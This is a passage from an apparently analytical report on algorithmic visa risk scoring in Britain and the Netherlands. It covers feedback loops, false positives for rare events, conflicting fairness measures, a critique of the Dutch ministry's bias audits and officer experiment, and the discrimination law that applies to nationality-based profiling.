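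Refusal rates differed greatly by region while the tool was in use. Narita cites figures showing that officers refused 27% of visit visa applications from Africa between September 2016 and September 2018, compared with 12% overall and 4% from North America. A feedback loop could explain these figures, but so could real differences in risk or prejudice that existed before 2015. To investigate this, the Home Office could compare how refusals changed after a nationality joined the list with how they changed for similar nationalities that narrowly stayed off it.

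The feedback loop might also have discouraged people from applying, and refusal statistics leave out people who never apply. Foxglove writes in *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* that academic and nonprofit organisations had stopped trying to bring colleagues from certain countries to Britain.

The first replacement, with the four conditions described above, did not use nationality. In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer scrutiny, based on asylum claims or on refusals for false information or deception. This basis is much narrower than counting all refusals, but officers who check one nationality's documents more closely will still tend to find more forgeries.

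Neal's inspectors examined 100 applications from the new system. In 81, they were fully satisfied that the sorting had not influenced the decision. In the other 19, the officer had written that they took the sorting result into account, which staff described as standard wording. This is fairly good evidence that officers no longer let the sorting decide the outcome, although their notes can't fully show what influenced them.

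### When a feedback loop grows, settles or fades

In a simple model of such a loop, groups A and B each submit 10,000 applications a year, and 5% of the applicants in each group would overstay. Officers normally refuse 10% of each group. In year 1, a strict new manager makes them refuse 14% of group B, which creates a gap of 4 percentage points.

The tool then responds to this gap. Suppose each point puts another 5% of group B in the red stream the following year, and a red rating raises an applicant's chance of refusal by 10 percentage points. Each point of this year's gap then adds 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 points to next year's. Let k be this number, and let d be the gap that the manager would cause without the tool:

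gap next year = d + k × gap this year

The table shows four versions. In the first and third, the manager leaves after one year, so d falls to zero; in the second, the manager stays. The third also assumes that a red rating adds 25 percentage points to the chance of refusal, so k is 1.25. The fourth replaces the formula with a suspect list. If officers refuse more than 12% of a group, everyone in it gets a red rating the next year, which raises the group's refusal rate to 18%.

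| Year | Manager leaves, k = 0.5 | Manager stays, k = 0.5 | Manager leaves, k = 1.25 | Manager leaves, suspect list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 7.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |

When k is below 1, the gap fades if the original cause disappears. If the cause remains, the gap settles at d / (1 − k), which is 8 points here, twice what the manager would have caused alone. When k is above 1, the gap grows even after the manager leaves. In this example it stops growing at 25 points, when everyone in group B has a red rating.

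After a single bad year, group B cannot leave the suspect list, because its 18% refusal rate is above the 12% threshold. Officers then refuse 800 more people a year from group B than from group A, although both groups are equally risky. If a red rating added only one point, group B's refusal rate would fall to 11% and it would leave the list.

The crucial unknown in the British case is how much a red rating itself raised the chance of refusal. The 48-point difference between red and green at Croydon does not measure this effect, because red applications may have been weaker. The Home Office could have measured it by hiding the colour from officers in a random sample of cases. It could also have broken this particular loop by no longer counting refusals as adverse events.

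### Why most flags for rare events are wrong

Even a score without racial bias produces mostly false alarms for rare events, as the first visa example showed. A more accurate tool does not help much if the event is rarer still. Suppose 100 of 10,000 travellers would overstay, and a tool flags 90% of them and 5% of the other 9,900. It flags 90 future overstayers and 495 people who would leave on time, so about 85% of its flags are wrong. For half of the flags to be right, the tool could wrongly flag only about 0.9% of the people who would leave on time.

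Terrorism and serious crime are much rarer than overstaying. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, cite an estimate that the EU's air passenger screening would produce 500,000 false positives a year at an assumed accuracy of 99.9%. They point out that removing bias would not solve this problem, although it would affect who is wrongly flagged.

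In its 2022 judgment on air passenger data, the EU's Court of Justice cited a European Commission working document from 2020. According to that document, human reviewers found that the automated hits were wrong for at least five out of six people identified in 2018 and 2019.

The share of real offenders could be even lower. Wernick and colleagues note that the court did not define "true positive" and that even verified results may include innocent people. EU countries do not have to report false positive rates, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the screening has improved since 2019. A useful public report would separate watchlist matches from profile matches and give the number of people in each group who turned out to have committed or planned a serious offence.

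Wernick and colleagues also surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland about how many false alarms they would accept. Each participant saw an example with 200 passengers and between 1 and 30 false alarms, then chose whether to prioritise finding criminals or protecting innocent passengers' privacy. From these answers, they estimated that participants would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers (13%) and about 22 per 200 ferry passengers.

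These results suggest considerable public support for screening, but the small example may have hidden how many false alarms it would produce. At a rate of 13%, screening 500 million passengers a year would produce about 65 million. Trust in the police is also high in Finland, and only 2.1% of participants said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination there. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the views of people who expect officers to stop them more often than others.

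### Why two kinds of fairness can conflict

Suppose the screening tool from the first visa example checks 10,000 visitors from each of two countries. It flags 80% of future overstayers and 10% of everyone else. As in that example, 2% of visitors from country A would overstay, but 6% of visitors from country B would.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Future overstayers flagged | 160 | 480 |
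| Honest visitors flagged | 980 | 940 |
| Precision | 14% | 34% |

Honest visitors from the two countries are equally likely to get a false alarm, but a flag is much more likely to be correct for a visitor from country B. To raise the precision for country A to 34% while still catching 80% of its overstayers, the tool could flag only about 313 of its honest visitors, or 3.2%. Honest visitors from country B would then be about three times as likely to get a false alarm as those from country A.

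The conflict follows from the definition of precision:

precision / (1 − precision) = base rate / (1 − base rate) × detection rate / false positive rate

The detection rate is the share of future overstayers whom the tool flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest visitors whom it flags. If two groups have the same detection rate and the same false positive rate but different base rates, the tool's precision must differ between them, unless it never flags an honest visitor.

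An authority therefore has to choose between equal precision, which means that an officer can trust a flag equally for both groups, and equal error rates, which mean that an honest Ghanaian is no more likely to be wrongly flagged than an honest visitor from elsewhere. Equal error rates seem more important when a flag leads to detention or long delays, because honest people suffer these when they are wrongly flagged. But neither choice corrects bad data. If country B's 6% is only the result of more checks, the authority will be adjusting for a difference that does not exist.

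### The case for using nationality

Governments are right that overstay rates can differ considerably between nationalities. The US Department of Homeland Security estimated that 49.5% of Chadian and 7.7% of Cuban visitors on business or tourist visas overstayed in the 2023 fiscal year. Such estimates can be wrong if the department fails to match a departure to an arrival, and they cover only people who received a visa. But bad records are unlikely to explain all of a difference this large, and ignoring it could mean checking many low-risk visitors while missing some high-risk ones.

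Asylum rates also differ, and the Home Office uses them in its profiles. Neal describes a profile based on nationality, a six-month visa and the place of application. The Home Office justified it with evidence that about 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. That rate may be far above the average, but about 94% had not claimed asylum. The inspectors thought the profile was too broad and could not see how it would help, because officers could not tell from it what to check. It could still cause delays. In a worldwide sample from November 2022, the Home Office decided 92% of non-complex applications within 15 working days but only 50% of complex ones.

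Another good argument for written rules is that officers may be more prejudiced without them. At one British office, inspectors learned that staff had to refer all first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker. The official rules did not require this, and the inspectors could not establish a legal basis for it. An informal rule like this is much cruder than a profile that covers one nationality and sets further specific conditions, and it is harder for outsiders to discover.

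With written profiles, officials also have to give reasons, which others can criticise. Each British profile had an equality assessment, and Neal thought most of those he sampled were very good. But five of the ten cited Wikipedia for statistics, and one linked to an article about the population of a different country.

Extra scrutiny can also find real fraud. Neal reports that the Croydon team doing the additional checks identified 80 to 100 forgeries in one week, a notable increase on the period before the new system. To judge whether the profiles help find forgeries, the Home Office would need to check a random sample of unflagged applications just as thoroughly. If it found forgeries almost as often there, the profiles would be adding little to the value of the extra checks.

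Testing whether rules restrain prejudice requires a different comparison. The Home Office could randomly divide similar applications between officers who follow written profiles and officers who choose their own checks. For each nationality, it could then compare how much fraud the two groups found and how many honest applicants they delayed or refused. Independent reviewers would have to reassess the refusals without knowing which group had made them.

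## Testing a visa algorithm for bias

The Dutch visa algorithm has a fuller public record of bias tests than any other scoring system described so far. The foreign ministry commissioned three outside reviews and ran two experiments on its own officers. Most of the results measure something narrower than whether equally risky applicants get equal treatment.

### A second opinion and a rejected study

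On 12 March 2021, the data protection officer at the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken advised the ministry to stop profiling visa applicants immediately. The ministry then asked a consultancy, Privacy Management Partners, for a second opinion. In its May 2022 report, the firm judged the algorithm fair on condition that it contained no bias, but nobody had tested for bias, and the firm said it could not tell whether there was any without a statistical study.

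The consultants expected officers to refuse a larger share of applications with a risk profile because they examined them more closely. They thought the profiling did not cause any harm that followed from a refusal, since the officer still needed a ground in the Visa Code. But suppose Ama and a Thai applicant both submit a bank statement with a large unexplained deposit. The officer notices the deposit in Ama's file, which is on the intensive track, but misses it in the Thai applicant's file, which is on the fast track. Ama's refusal may be lawful, but she would have got her visa if she had matched the other profile.

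To get the missing statistics, the ministry turned to the Rijks ICT Gilde, a group of IT specialists within the Dutch government. The guild analysed 2,459,293 applications from January 2018 to December 2022, but the ministry did not accept its final report. The foreign minister gave the reasons in April 2024, in answers to parliament published as Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2024):

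- The guild had studied the link between profiles and officers' decisions, although the ministry had asked about bias in the algorithm itself.
- It had assumed that officers should approve applications on the fast track and refuse those on the intensive track.
- It had suggested that decisions that departed from the track could be a sign of confirmation bias.
- It had compared the system with Britain's, although the Dutch profiles never use nationality alone.

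If the minister described the report correctly, the objections about the tracks are convincing. The intensive track is not a recommendation to refuse, and officers who often depart from a track are evidently not following it blindly.

The objection about the research question is much weaker. Officers' refusals help determine the profiles, so a link between profiles and decisions can affect the algorithm. The ministry later accepted a study that examined the same link. The comparison with Britain was also reasonable, because the British streaming tool combined some nationalities with other traits, as the Dutch profiles do.

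### What SigmaRed measured

The ministry next hired SigmaRed and gave it a similar dataset of 2,470,413 applications, from January 2019 to January 2024. For its bias tests, SigmaRed kept only applications to the Netherlands that had a profile and a decision. Judging by its figures, a little over a million remained.

Leaving out people without a profile can distort a comparison between countries. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 100 from each get a risk profile. The other 900 from the first country all get a favourable profile. Of the other 900 from the second, 100 get a favourable profile and 800 get none. Applicants from both countries have a 10% chance of a risk profile, but among those with any profile, the rates are 10% and 50%. Leaving out people without a profile could also hide a real difference.

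SigmaRed's main measure was the disparate impact ratio, here the rate at which one group gets a risk profile divided by the rate for another. The average ratios for age, sex and marital status were close to 1. For nationality, the average was 4.135, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 7.848.

The mean ratio does not show that a typical nationality was four times as likely as others to get a risk profile. If one group has four times the others' rate and another has a quarter of it, their ratios are 4 and 0.25, which average 2.1 rather than 1. The standard deviation is also larger than the mean, which suggests that a few extreme ratios pulled the average up. Even so, the algorithm clearly sorted some nationalities very differently from others.

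SigmaRed then adjusted for past refusals:

normalised ratio = ratio of risk-profile rates / ratio of refusal rates

After this step, the average for nationality was close to 1 and the standard deviation fell to 0.064. SigmaRed treated values between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable, citing California's 1972 guidelines on selecting employees. It concluded that there was no disproportionate discrimination by age, sex or marital status, and that Yemenis were the only nationality with a problem.

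The employment rule compares how often an employer selects people from different groups, without first dividing those rates by the employer's earlier decisions. Without that division, the mean of 4.135 for nationality is far outside SigmaRed's acceptable range.

### Why dividing by refusals can hide unfair decisions

Suppose officers refuse applicants from country B four times as often as those from country A, and the algorithm gives them risk profiles four times as often. Independent reviewers later re-examine every refusal and find that all the refusals for country A were justified, but only a quarter of those for country B.

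| | Country A | Country B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Risk profiles | 100 | 400 | 4 |
| Refusals | 80 | 320 | 4 |
| Justified refusals | 80 | 80 | 1 |

The normalised ratio is 4 / 4 = 1, a perfect result. If SigmaRed could divide by justified refusals instead, the ratio would be 4 / 1 = 4.

A fairer algorithm would do worse on this test. If it gave only 100 applicants from country B a risk profile, the same number as from country A, the normalised ratio would be 1 / 4 = 0.25. Under SigmaRed's method, this would count as a bias in favour of country B, although the algorithm had only avoided reproducing the officers' mistakes.

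The adjustment helps show whether the algorithm amplifies existing differences, for example by turning a fourfold gap in refusals into a tenfold gap in risk profiles. SigmaRed found little sign of this. But refusals are an input to the profiles, so the two should match closely if the algorithm reproduces old decisions, whether or not those decisions were fair.

SigmaRed also compared each group's results in 2022 and 2023, a test with a similar weakness. In its example, officers refuse 2% of men from Asia and the algorithm gives 20% of them a risk profile. If these figures rise to 2.2% and 22% the next year, SigmaRed counts the result as fair because the ratio is 10 in both years. An algorithm could therefore pass by being equally unfair in both years. SigmaRed also recommends checking that no group's risk-profile rate exceeds its refusal rate, and this example fails that check.

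### Why Yemenis stood out

The normalised ratio of 0.525 for Yemenis, which the ministry gives as 0.52, comes from the comparison over time. SigmaRed's chart is headed "2023 vs 2022", but the method does not specify which year is the numerator. Yemenis' risk-profile rate relative to their refusal rate roughly halved if the numerator is 2023, and nearly doubled if it is 2022. SigmaRed interprets the figure as bias against Yemenis, which makes sense only if the numerator is 2022.

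The comparison between nationalities is clearer. The ratio for Yemenis exceeded the upper limit of 1.2 by 14.92%, which puts it at about 1.38. Yemeni women also did worse than Yemeni men, with a normalised ratio of 1.33.

The ministry attributes the result to records from its partner organisations. According to the minister's answers in the Tweede Kamer document, 2.46% of Yemeni applications had a hit in these records, compared with an average of 0.63% for other nationalities. The largest difference was in asylum claims after a short-stay visa, which 2.02% of Yemenis made, compared with 0.17% of others.

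This could plausibly explain why Yemenis have more risk profiles than their refusals alone would predict, since the profiles depend on hits as well as refusals. A twelvefold difference in asylum claims is also better evidence than a difference in refusals, because it reflects what visitors did after they arrived. But it does not explain the change in Yemenis' results between 2022 and 2023, which the minister's figure of 0.52 measures.

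Refusals probably contributed too. At a hit rate of 2.46%, a group gets a risk profile only if officers have refused more than 16% of its applications. Some Yemeni subgroups may have had hit rates above 5%, where refusals no longer matter, but the minister also mentions a high refusal rate. Yemenis submitted only 0.121% of applications, or about 3,000 at most, so the asylum figure represents no more than about 60 people in five years.

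An audit of 138 nationalities can also produce an outlier by chance. To guard against this, statisticians use the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm across all the tests. SigmaRed mistakenly calls this measure irrelevant because the algorithm cannot put anyone in a wrong group. The measure concerns errors in the audit's own tests.

### Whether a profile changes the decision

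In March 2023, officers refused 33% of applications on the intensive track and 3.5% on the low-risk track, according to ministry figures cited by Lighthouse Reports. The gap could exist because the intensive track contains weaker applications, because officers check them more closely, or because the label makes officers suspicious.

SigmaRed tried to separate the profile's effect from that of applicants' traits using inverse probability weighting. This method estimates how likely each application was to get its profile, given the applicant's traits, and gives more weight to applications whose profiles were less likely. An application with a 20% chance of getting its profile counts five times (1 / 0.2), while one with a 100% chance counts once. The result was 0.868, meaning a favourable profile was associated with an 87-percentage-point increase in the chance of approval.

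This method requires similar applicants who match different profiles, and the Dutch data contain very few. SigmaRed controlled for the same seven traits the ministry uses to build its profiles. Applicants who share all seven and apply in the same month will match the same profiles, so comparable applicants match different profiles mainly when a group's profile has changed between months.

SigmaRed reports that its model scores 0.98 at telling the two groups apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For this method, such a high score is a warning sign, because the traits almost completely determine the profile and leave hardly anyone to compare. SigmaRed instead presents the score as a reason to trust the result.

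The estimate also does not fit the approval rates. If a favourable profile raised the approval rate by 87 percentage points on average, giving every applicant a risk profile would leave at most 13% of applications approved. Yet officers approved 67% of applications on the intensive track in March 2023. Assignment to that track also depends on records about the applicant or sponsor, so the two groups are not identical, but this can hardly explain so large a gap.

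An arithmetical error might explain it. Suppose officers approve 870 of 900 applications with a favourable profile and 67 of 100 with a risk profile. The approval rates are about 97% and 67%, so the real difference is about 0.30. If the traits predict the profile perfectly, every application has a weight of 1. Dividing each group's approvals by all 1,000 applications then gives 0.87 − 0.07 = 0.80. SigmaRed's description of its calculation is too brief to establish whether this happened.

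SigmaRed warns that its result does not prove causation, since officers also consider factors missing from the data, such as an applicant's funds. Elsewhere in the report, however, it states that the algorithm plays no causal role in officers' decisions, a claim its analysis does not support either.

The profile thresholds allow a better test with existing data. Among groups with a hit rate between 1% and 5%, those with a refusal rate of 16.1% get a risk profile and those with 15.9% get no profile, although officers have refused them at almost the same rate. If refusals then rose in the groups just above the threshold but not in those just below it, the profile would be the likely cause. SigmaRed rejected simple before-and-after comparisons because events such as a political crisis can also change refusal rates. Comparing groups on either side of the threshold would largely avoid this problem,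 since such events should affect both.

The ministry, however, points to a fall in the refusal rate on the intensive track, from nearly 56% in 2017 to about 33%, while the rate on the fast track has remained fairly stable. The minister concludes that the profiles do not lead to ever higher refusal rates on the intensive track.

The trend is good evidence against runaway growth in that rate. But a feedback loop can still settle at an unfair level, and the rate can fall simply because more people enter the track. If officers refused 560 of 1,000 intensive applications in one year and 990 of 3,000 in another, the rate would fall from 56% to 33% while the number of refusals rose by more than three quarters. To rule this out, the ministry would need to publish the number of applications on each track, preferably by nationality.

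### The experiment with 42 officers

Both the rejected guild report and SigmaRed recommended an experiment on how the tracks influence officers. The ministry had already run one in 2019, which found no influence, and repeated it in 2023. Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Bias experiment* (2024) describes the method and results.

The ministry gave 42 visa officers the same six invented applications on paper. Each sheet listed a few facts, such as nationality, occupation, finances and travel history, and was labelled "fast", "regular" or "intensive". Every officer saw two applications with each label, and the label on each application varied between officers. One applicant was a married Surinamese mother of two who wanted to spend three weeks with family in Rotterdam. Another was a Filipino celebrity chef living in Los Angeles.

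Officers had to approve or refuse each application and rate how certain they were. All 42 approved the sixth application whatever its label, so the ministry left it out of the analysis. Approval rates for the other five ranged from 27% to 90%, so most were difficult enough for a label to make a difference.

| Label | Decisions | Approved | Average certainty (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 70 | 60% | 0.71 |
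| Regular | 69 | 68% | 0.66 |
| Intensive | 67 | 61% | 0.66 |

The approval rates did not follow the order expected if the labels influenced officers. The p-value was 0.57, so differences at least this large would occur in 57% of such experiments if the labels had no effect. The ministry concluded that the labels do not influence officers.

That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment could detect only large effects. A common formula for the smallest difference between two groups that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is:

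2.8 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the overall approval rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of decisions in the two groups. With p = 0.61, 70 fast decisions and 67 intensive ones, the result is about 0.23, or 23 percentage points. The estimate is rough because it treats each officer's decisions as independent. The data are compatible with the intensive label lowering approvals by 15 points, which is half the gap between the real tracks in March 2023, or raising them by 17 points.

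The ministry had planned for an even less sensitive test. It chose the number of officers by assuming an effect size of 0.5, which it called average, although researchers usually call 0.25 medium and 0.4 large on the scale used for this type of analysis. With approval rates like these, an effect of 0.5 means a gap of roughly 60 percentage points between applications labelled fast and those labelled intensive. The experiment was more sensitive than planned because each officer decided several cases, but it still could not rule out effects that would matter to applicants.

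Its design also prevented the effect that Privacy Management Partners had predicted. Under the instructions, officers could go with their first instinct and did not need to spend long on a case. They could not call the applicant for an interview or ask for another bank statement, so an "intensive" label could not lead them to new information. In their normal work, they also see a short description of the hit, which may influence them more than the word "intensive" alone.

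The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the label does not completely dominate an officer's first impression, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens when an officer spends an extra hour looking for problems in one person's file.

### Whether a sorting tool can produce false positives

SigmaRed dismissed most standard measures of accuracy and fairness because, in its view, no application can be in the wrong group. This is true in the narrow sense that any applicant who matches a profile, such as "unmarried Ghanaians on family visits", belongs in it by definition.

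A rule that only sorts cases can still produce false positives. If a hospital nurse sends a patient with a harmless rash to a queue for people who need urgent care, the patient is a false positive, even though the nurse made no diagnosis and may have followed the rules exactly. The Dutch risk profiles are meant to find applications that need more scrutiny, so a flagged applicant who did not need it is also a false positive.

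The ministry itself has treated groupings as right or wrong. According to Privacy Management Partners, the ministry tested a version of the algorithm without nationality and rejected it, partly because it wrongly put risky applications in favourable profiles, and vice versa. The minister later promised parliament continuous monitoring for potentially wrong classifications.

Officers approved 67% of intensive applications, which gives a rough starting point for estimating false positives. Some of those visitors may have overstayed, and others may have been approved only because the extra checks produced a document they needed. A careful audit would count as false positives only approved applicants who left on time and for whom the extra checks made no difference to the decision. It could then compare the share of false positives between nationalities.

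### What a sound audit would measure

An audit should judge the profiles by what visitors do after they arrive, not by how often officers refused similar applicants. The ministry could use Entry/Exit System data to calculate how many visitors from each track overstayed and, for each nationality, how many of those who left on time had been on the intensive track. The audit should count asylum claims separately, because claiming asylum is lawful. To cover refused applicants, it would also need an independent review of a sample of refusals.

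SigmaRed proposed measuring the influence of the tracks by giving risk profiles to applications that officers would normally approve. This would be informative, but honest applicants could face delays or even refusals because of the experiment. A fairer method is to take people who are on the intensive track only because of a profile and randomly divide them into three groups.

| Group | What the officer sees | How the officer checks the application |
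|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intensive track and the description of the hit | Intensive checks |
| 2 | Neither | The same intensive checks, which every application in this group gets |
| 3 | Neither | Whatever checks the officer considers necessary |

Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show the effect of the label, and comparing groups 2 and 3 would show the effect of closer checks. The experiment would exclude applications with a record about the applicant or sponsor, to limit the security risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, the ministry would need about 1,500 applications in each group. That is far more than it tested on paper, but small compared with the average of about 494,000 applications a year in the dataset SigmaRed received.

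The interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) agrees that this question needs more research. Its *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, an annex to a 2026 letter to parliament, says that the government's guidance on algorithms now recommends such research, following a motion on "blind" assessment. The assumption that scores do not affect officials is common in the Netherlands. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at 11 public bodies for *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* and found that many saw no link between selecting a case and how an official assessed it. The researchers also could not establish whether the bodies' selection tools were based on validated statistics.

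Group 3 would also test the ministry's best argument for the algorithm, which is that it reduces officers' prejudices. Privacy Management Partners considered this especially relevant, and unaided officers may treat some nationalities worse than the algorithm does. None of the Dutch tests compared unaided officers with the algorithm. If honest Ghanaians had more refusals and longer delays in group 3 than in group 1, abolishing the profiles would harm the people critics want to protect.

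Audits also need to test combinations of traits, because the profiles are made up of them. The only combination SigmaRed tested was nationality with sex; otherwise it changed one trait at a time. Suppose the algorithm flags 40% of young men from country P and nobody else from there, while it flags 10% of applicants from country Q regardless of age or sex. If young men make up a quarter of P's applicants, the overall rate is 10% for both countries. A test of nationality alone would find no difference, although a young man from P is four times as likely to be flagged as one from Q.

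According to Dutch News' *Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling* (2023), the ministry's data protection officer said that 17% of applications by Surinamese men went to the intensive track in 2022. Interpreting this figure would require the rates for Surinamese women and for men of other nationalities. Testing every combination of 138 nationalities, two sexes and five age groups would mean testing 1,380 groups. If the algorithm treated them all equally, about 69 would still look unusual at the common 5% significance level, so auditors should confirm any finding with new data.

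None of these tests measured race or ethnicity. The Dutch tool Selectiviteitsscan, developed in 2025, can link an agency's records to the national statistics office's data on migration background without letting the agency see those data. It can also reveal unequal treatment by human officials. Monterie (2026), in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*, reports that, according to the Dutch data protection authority, the tax office may use sensitive data in exceptional cases to check for discrimination.

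This approach is limited for visas because the statistics office will have no such data on most people who have never lived in the Netherlands, but it should have data on their sponsors. An auditor could compare similar applicants whose Dutch hosts do and do not have a migration background, to test whether people like Ama's sister find it harder to receive visitors.

Algorithm Audit, a European organisation that tests algorithms for bias, studied the whole process of Dutch checks on student grants. It used data from the statistics office to examine who was in the initial population, whom the risk profile selected, whom officials then chose by hand and how far they followed the algorithm. It also covered actual misuse and the students who objected. An outside visa audit with the same structure could find the step where a difference between groups arises.

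Outsiders do not have that kind of access to the visa algorithm. The ministry chose the auditors, set their questions and decided whether to accept their reports. It sent parliament redacted copies of the guild's and SigmaRed's studies, and members could read the full versions only in confidence. To make the next audit more credible, the ministry could let independent researchers analyse the data in a secure environment, agree on the measures before anyone sees the results, and commit to publishing the findings whatever they are.

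Applicants need some access too. Serdouni's *Nederland weigert visum aan Marokkaanse, daarna duikt geheim algoritme op* describes a Moroccan woman who applied in September 2023 to visit her husband in the Netherlands. The algorithm's role in her case became known only during the legal proceedings that followed. If the ministry told every applicant which track they were on and which profile they matched, people could report errors that no statistical test would find, such as a wrong occupation code or a hit that belonged to someone else.

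## When scoring by nationality is race discrimination

A better audit could show how often the Dutch algorithm flags Ghanaians who would have left on time, but not whether flagging them is lawful. Governments may treat foreigners differently because of their nationality, as every visa system does, but not because of their race. The legal dispute is about rules that mention only nationality but mostly affect people of one race.

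Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A border officer who questions a traveller because she is Black discriminates directly. A profile for unmarried Ghanaians on family visits does not mention race, but nearly everyone it covers is Black, so it may discriminate indirectly.

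| Traveller | Rule that flags Ghanaian nationals | Rule that flags Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Ama, with a Ghanaian passport | Flagged | Flagged |
| Kofi, with a Canadian passport | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Ama's neighbour from Accra's Lebanese community, with a Ghanaian passport | Flagged | Not flagged |

Governments can cite Kofi and the neighbour to argue that nationality and race are different, but critics can reply that very few Ghanaians are like the neighbour.

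### What the UN convention forbids

The International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination, adopted in 1965, covers distinctions based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Such a distinction is discriminatory if its purpose or effect is to impair people's equal enjoyment of human rights, so a state can breach the convention without intending to.

The convention does not apply to distinctions between citizens and non-citizens, so the Netherlands can require a visa from Ama but not from a Dutch woman. The convention also leaves states free to make laws on nationality, citizenship and naturalisation, provided that these do not discriminate against a particular nationality. This condition concerns laws about who is or can become a citizen, so it does not clearly prohibit a visa profile that singles out Ghanaians.

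Neither clause clearly covers a rule that treats some foreigners worse than others. The UN committee that monitors the convention said in 2004 that different treatment based on citizenship or immigration status is discriminatory unless it serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it.

The International Court of Justice later took a narrower view in *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates*. In 2017 the Emirates had ordered Qataris to leave and barred them from entering. In February 2021 the court ruled by 11 votes to 6 that "national origin" does not include a person's current nationality, because people are born with their origin but can change their nationality. It added that the convention does not prevent states from restricting foreigners' entry on the basis of current nationality. The ruling is a strong precedent for governments that use nationality in visa profiles.

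But it does not protect every such profile. In *Ukraine v. Russia* (2024), the same court held that a seemingly neutral measure can be racial discrimination if it disproportionately harms an ethnic group and no reason unrelated to ethnicity explains the harm. A much higher overstay rate could be such a reason, but a high refusal rate would be less convincing because officers' prejudice may have produced it.

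### UN guidance on algorithms and digital borders

The UN committee addressed algorithmic profiling in its General Recommendation No. 36 (2020), which is about law enforcement. It advises states to assess a system's effects on human rights before using it, disclose that they use it, and let researchers and civil society examine the code. It also advises them to consider a trial period under independent supervision. This advice is not binding, and a foreign ministry could argue that a visa office is not a law enforcement body. But the advice fits the Dutch algorithm well because its code is still not public.

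As the UN's special rapporteur on racism, Achiume (2021) examined borders in *Racial and xenophobic discrimination and the use of digital technologies*. She argues that governments cannot excuse the harms she describes by calling them permissible distinctions between citizens and non-citizens. She thinks borders need particular attention because foreigners have fewer legal protections there and officials have wide powers that courts often cannot review. She adds that discrimination can result from trying to be efficient as well as from hostility, and that states may have to ban technologies whose effects they cannot control.

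One of Achiume's examples is Dublin airport, where people with electronic passports from certain countries, most of them white and affluent, can use self-service gates. Everyone else has to see an officer. The rule depends on the passport, so a Black French citizen can use the gates and a white South African cannot. But most Black people have passports that do not qualify, so Black people are more likely to have to queue.

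States can reply that EU citizens have a legal right to move freely within the EU, and that no visa policy could work without distinguishing between countries. These are good reasons for different entry rules, but they do not automatically justify additional checks.

### The Hague ruling on border checks

The European Convention on Human Rights bans discrimination in the enjoyment of the rights it protects. Its Protocol 12, which the Netherlands has accepted, extends the ban to everything a public authority does. In *Amnesty Netherlands c.s. v The State of the Netherlands* (2023), the Court of Appeal of The Hague applied these rules to the Marechaussee, the Dutch military border police.

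The case concerned people arriving from other Schengen countries. Officers may not carry out full border checks on these passengers, but they may stop some of them to look for illegal migrants. One of the two men who sued, a pilot, had flown into Rotterdam The Hague Airport four or five times between March and June 2015, and officers had stopped him three times.

The Dutch state admitted that officers sometimes used ethnic appearance, but said they did so only when necessary and together with other indicators. It gave the example of Vietnamese migrants who climbed into lorries bound for Britain. If officers saw two people who looked Asian walking between parked lorries at three in the morning, the state said, the pair's appearance could contribute to the decision to check them.

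The judges first asked whether officers would have selected the same person without the ethnic trait (the "but for" test). They concluded that the state's own claim that using ethnicity was necessary implied that it had changed whom officers selected. It did not matter that other indicators, such as the time and place, had also been decisive.

Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, nothing can justify a difference in treatment based "exclusively or to a decisive extent" on ethnicity. The Dutch judges therefore found the practice discriminatory. They added that even if ethnicity had played a smaller part, the state would have needed "very weighty reasons", and it had offered none. For example, it had no figures on how often appearance correctly indicated nationality. On 14 February 2023 they banned the state from selecting people for these checks wholly or partly on the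 basis of race.

The European Court of Human Rights has also found ethnic discrimination in an immigration rule that did not mention ethnicity. Danish law set a condition for bringing a foreign spouse to Denmark but exempted people who had been citizens for at least 28 years. Ousmane Biao, a Danish citizen born in Togo, could not use the exemption to bring his Ghanaian wife. In *Biao v. Denmark* (2016), the court held that the rule indirectly discriminated because it favoured Danes of Danish ethnic origin. A government therefore cannot defend an immigration rule just by showing that it refers to citizenship rather than ethnicity.

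### How the foreign ministry reads the ruling

The Dutch foreign minister cited the Hague ruling to defend the visa algorithm. According to the minister's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023), the judges held that distinguishing by nationality in a risk assessment is not in itself discrimination if the distinction is relevant to deciding a visa application correctly.

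The judgment contains no such finding. It does not discuss visa applications, and its order concerns race. The judges discussed nationality mainly in a passage they called "redundant", meaning the outcome did not depend on it. There they agreed with the claimants that nationality is a legal category that officers cannot normally infer from appearance. This counted against the state, because officers had used appearance to guess nationality.

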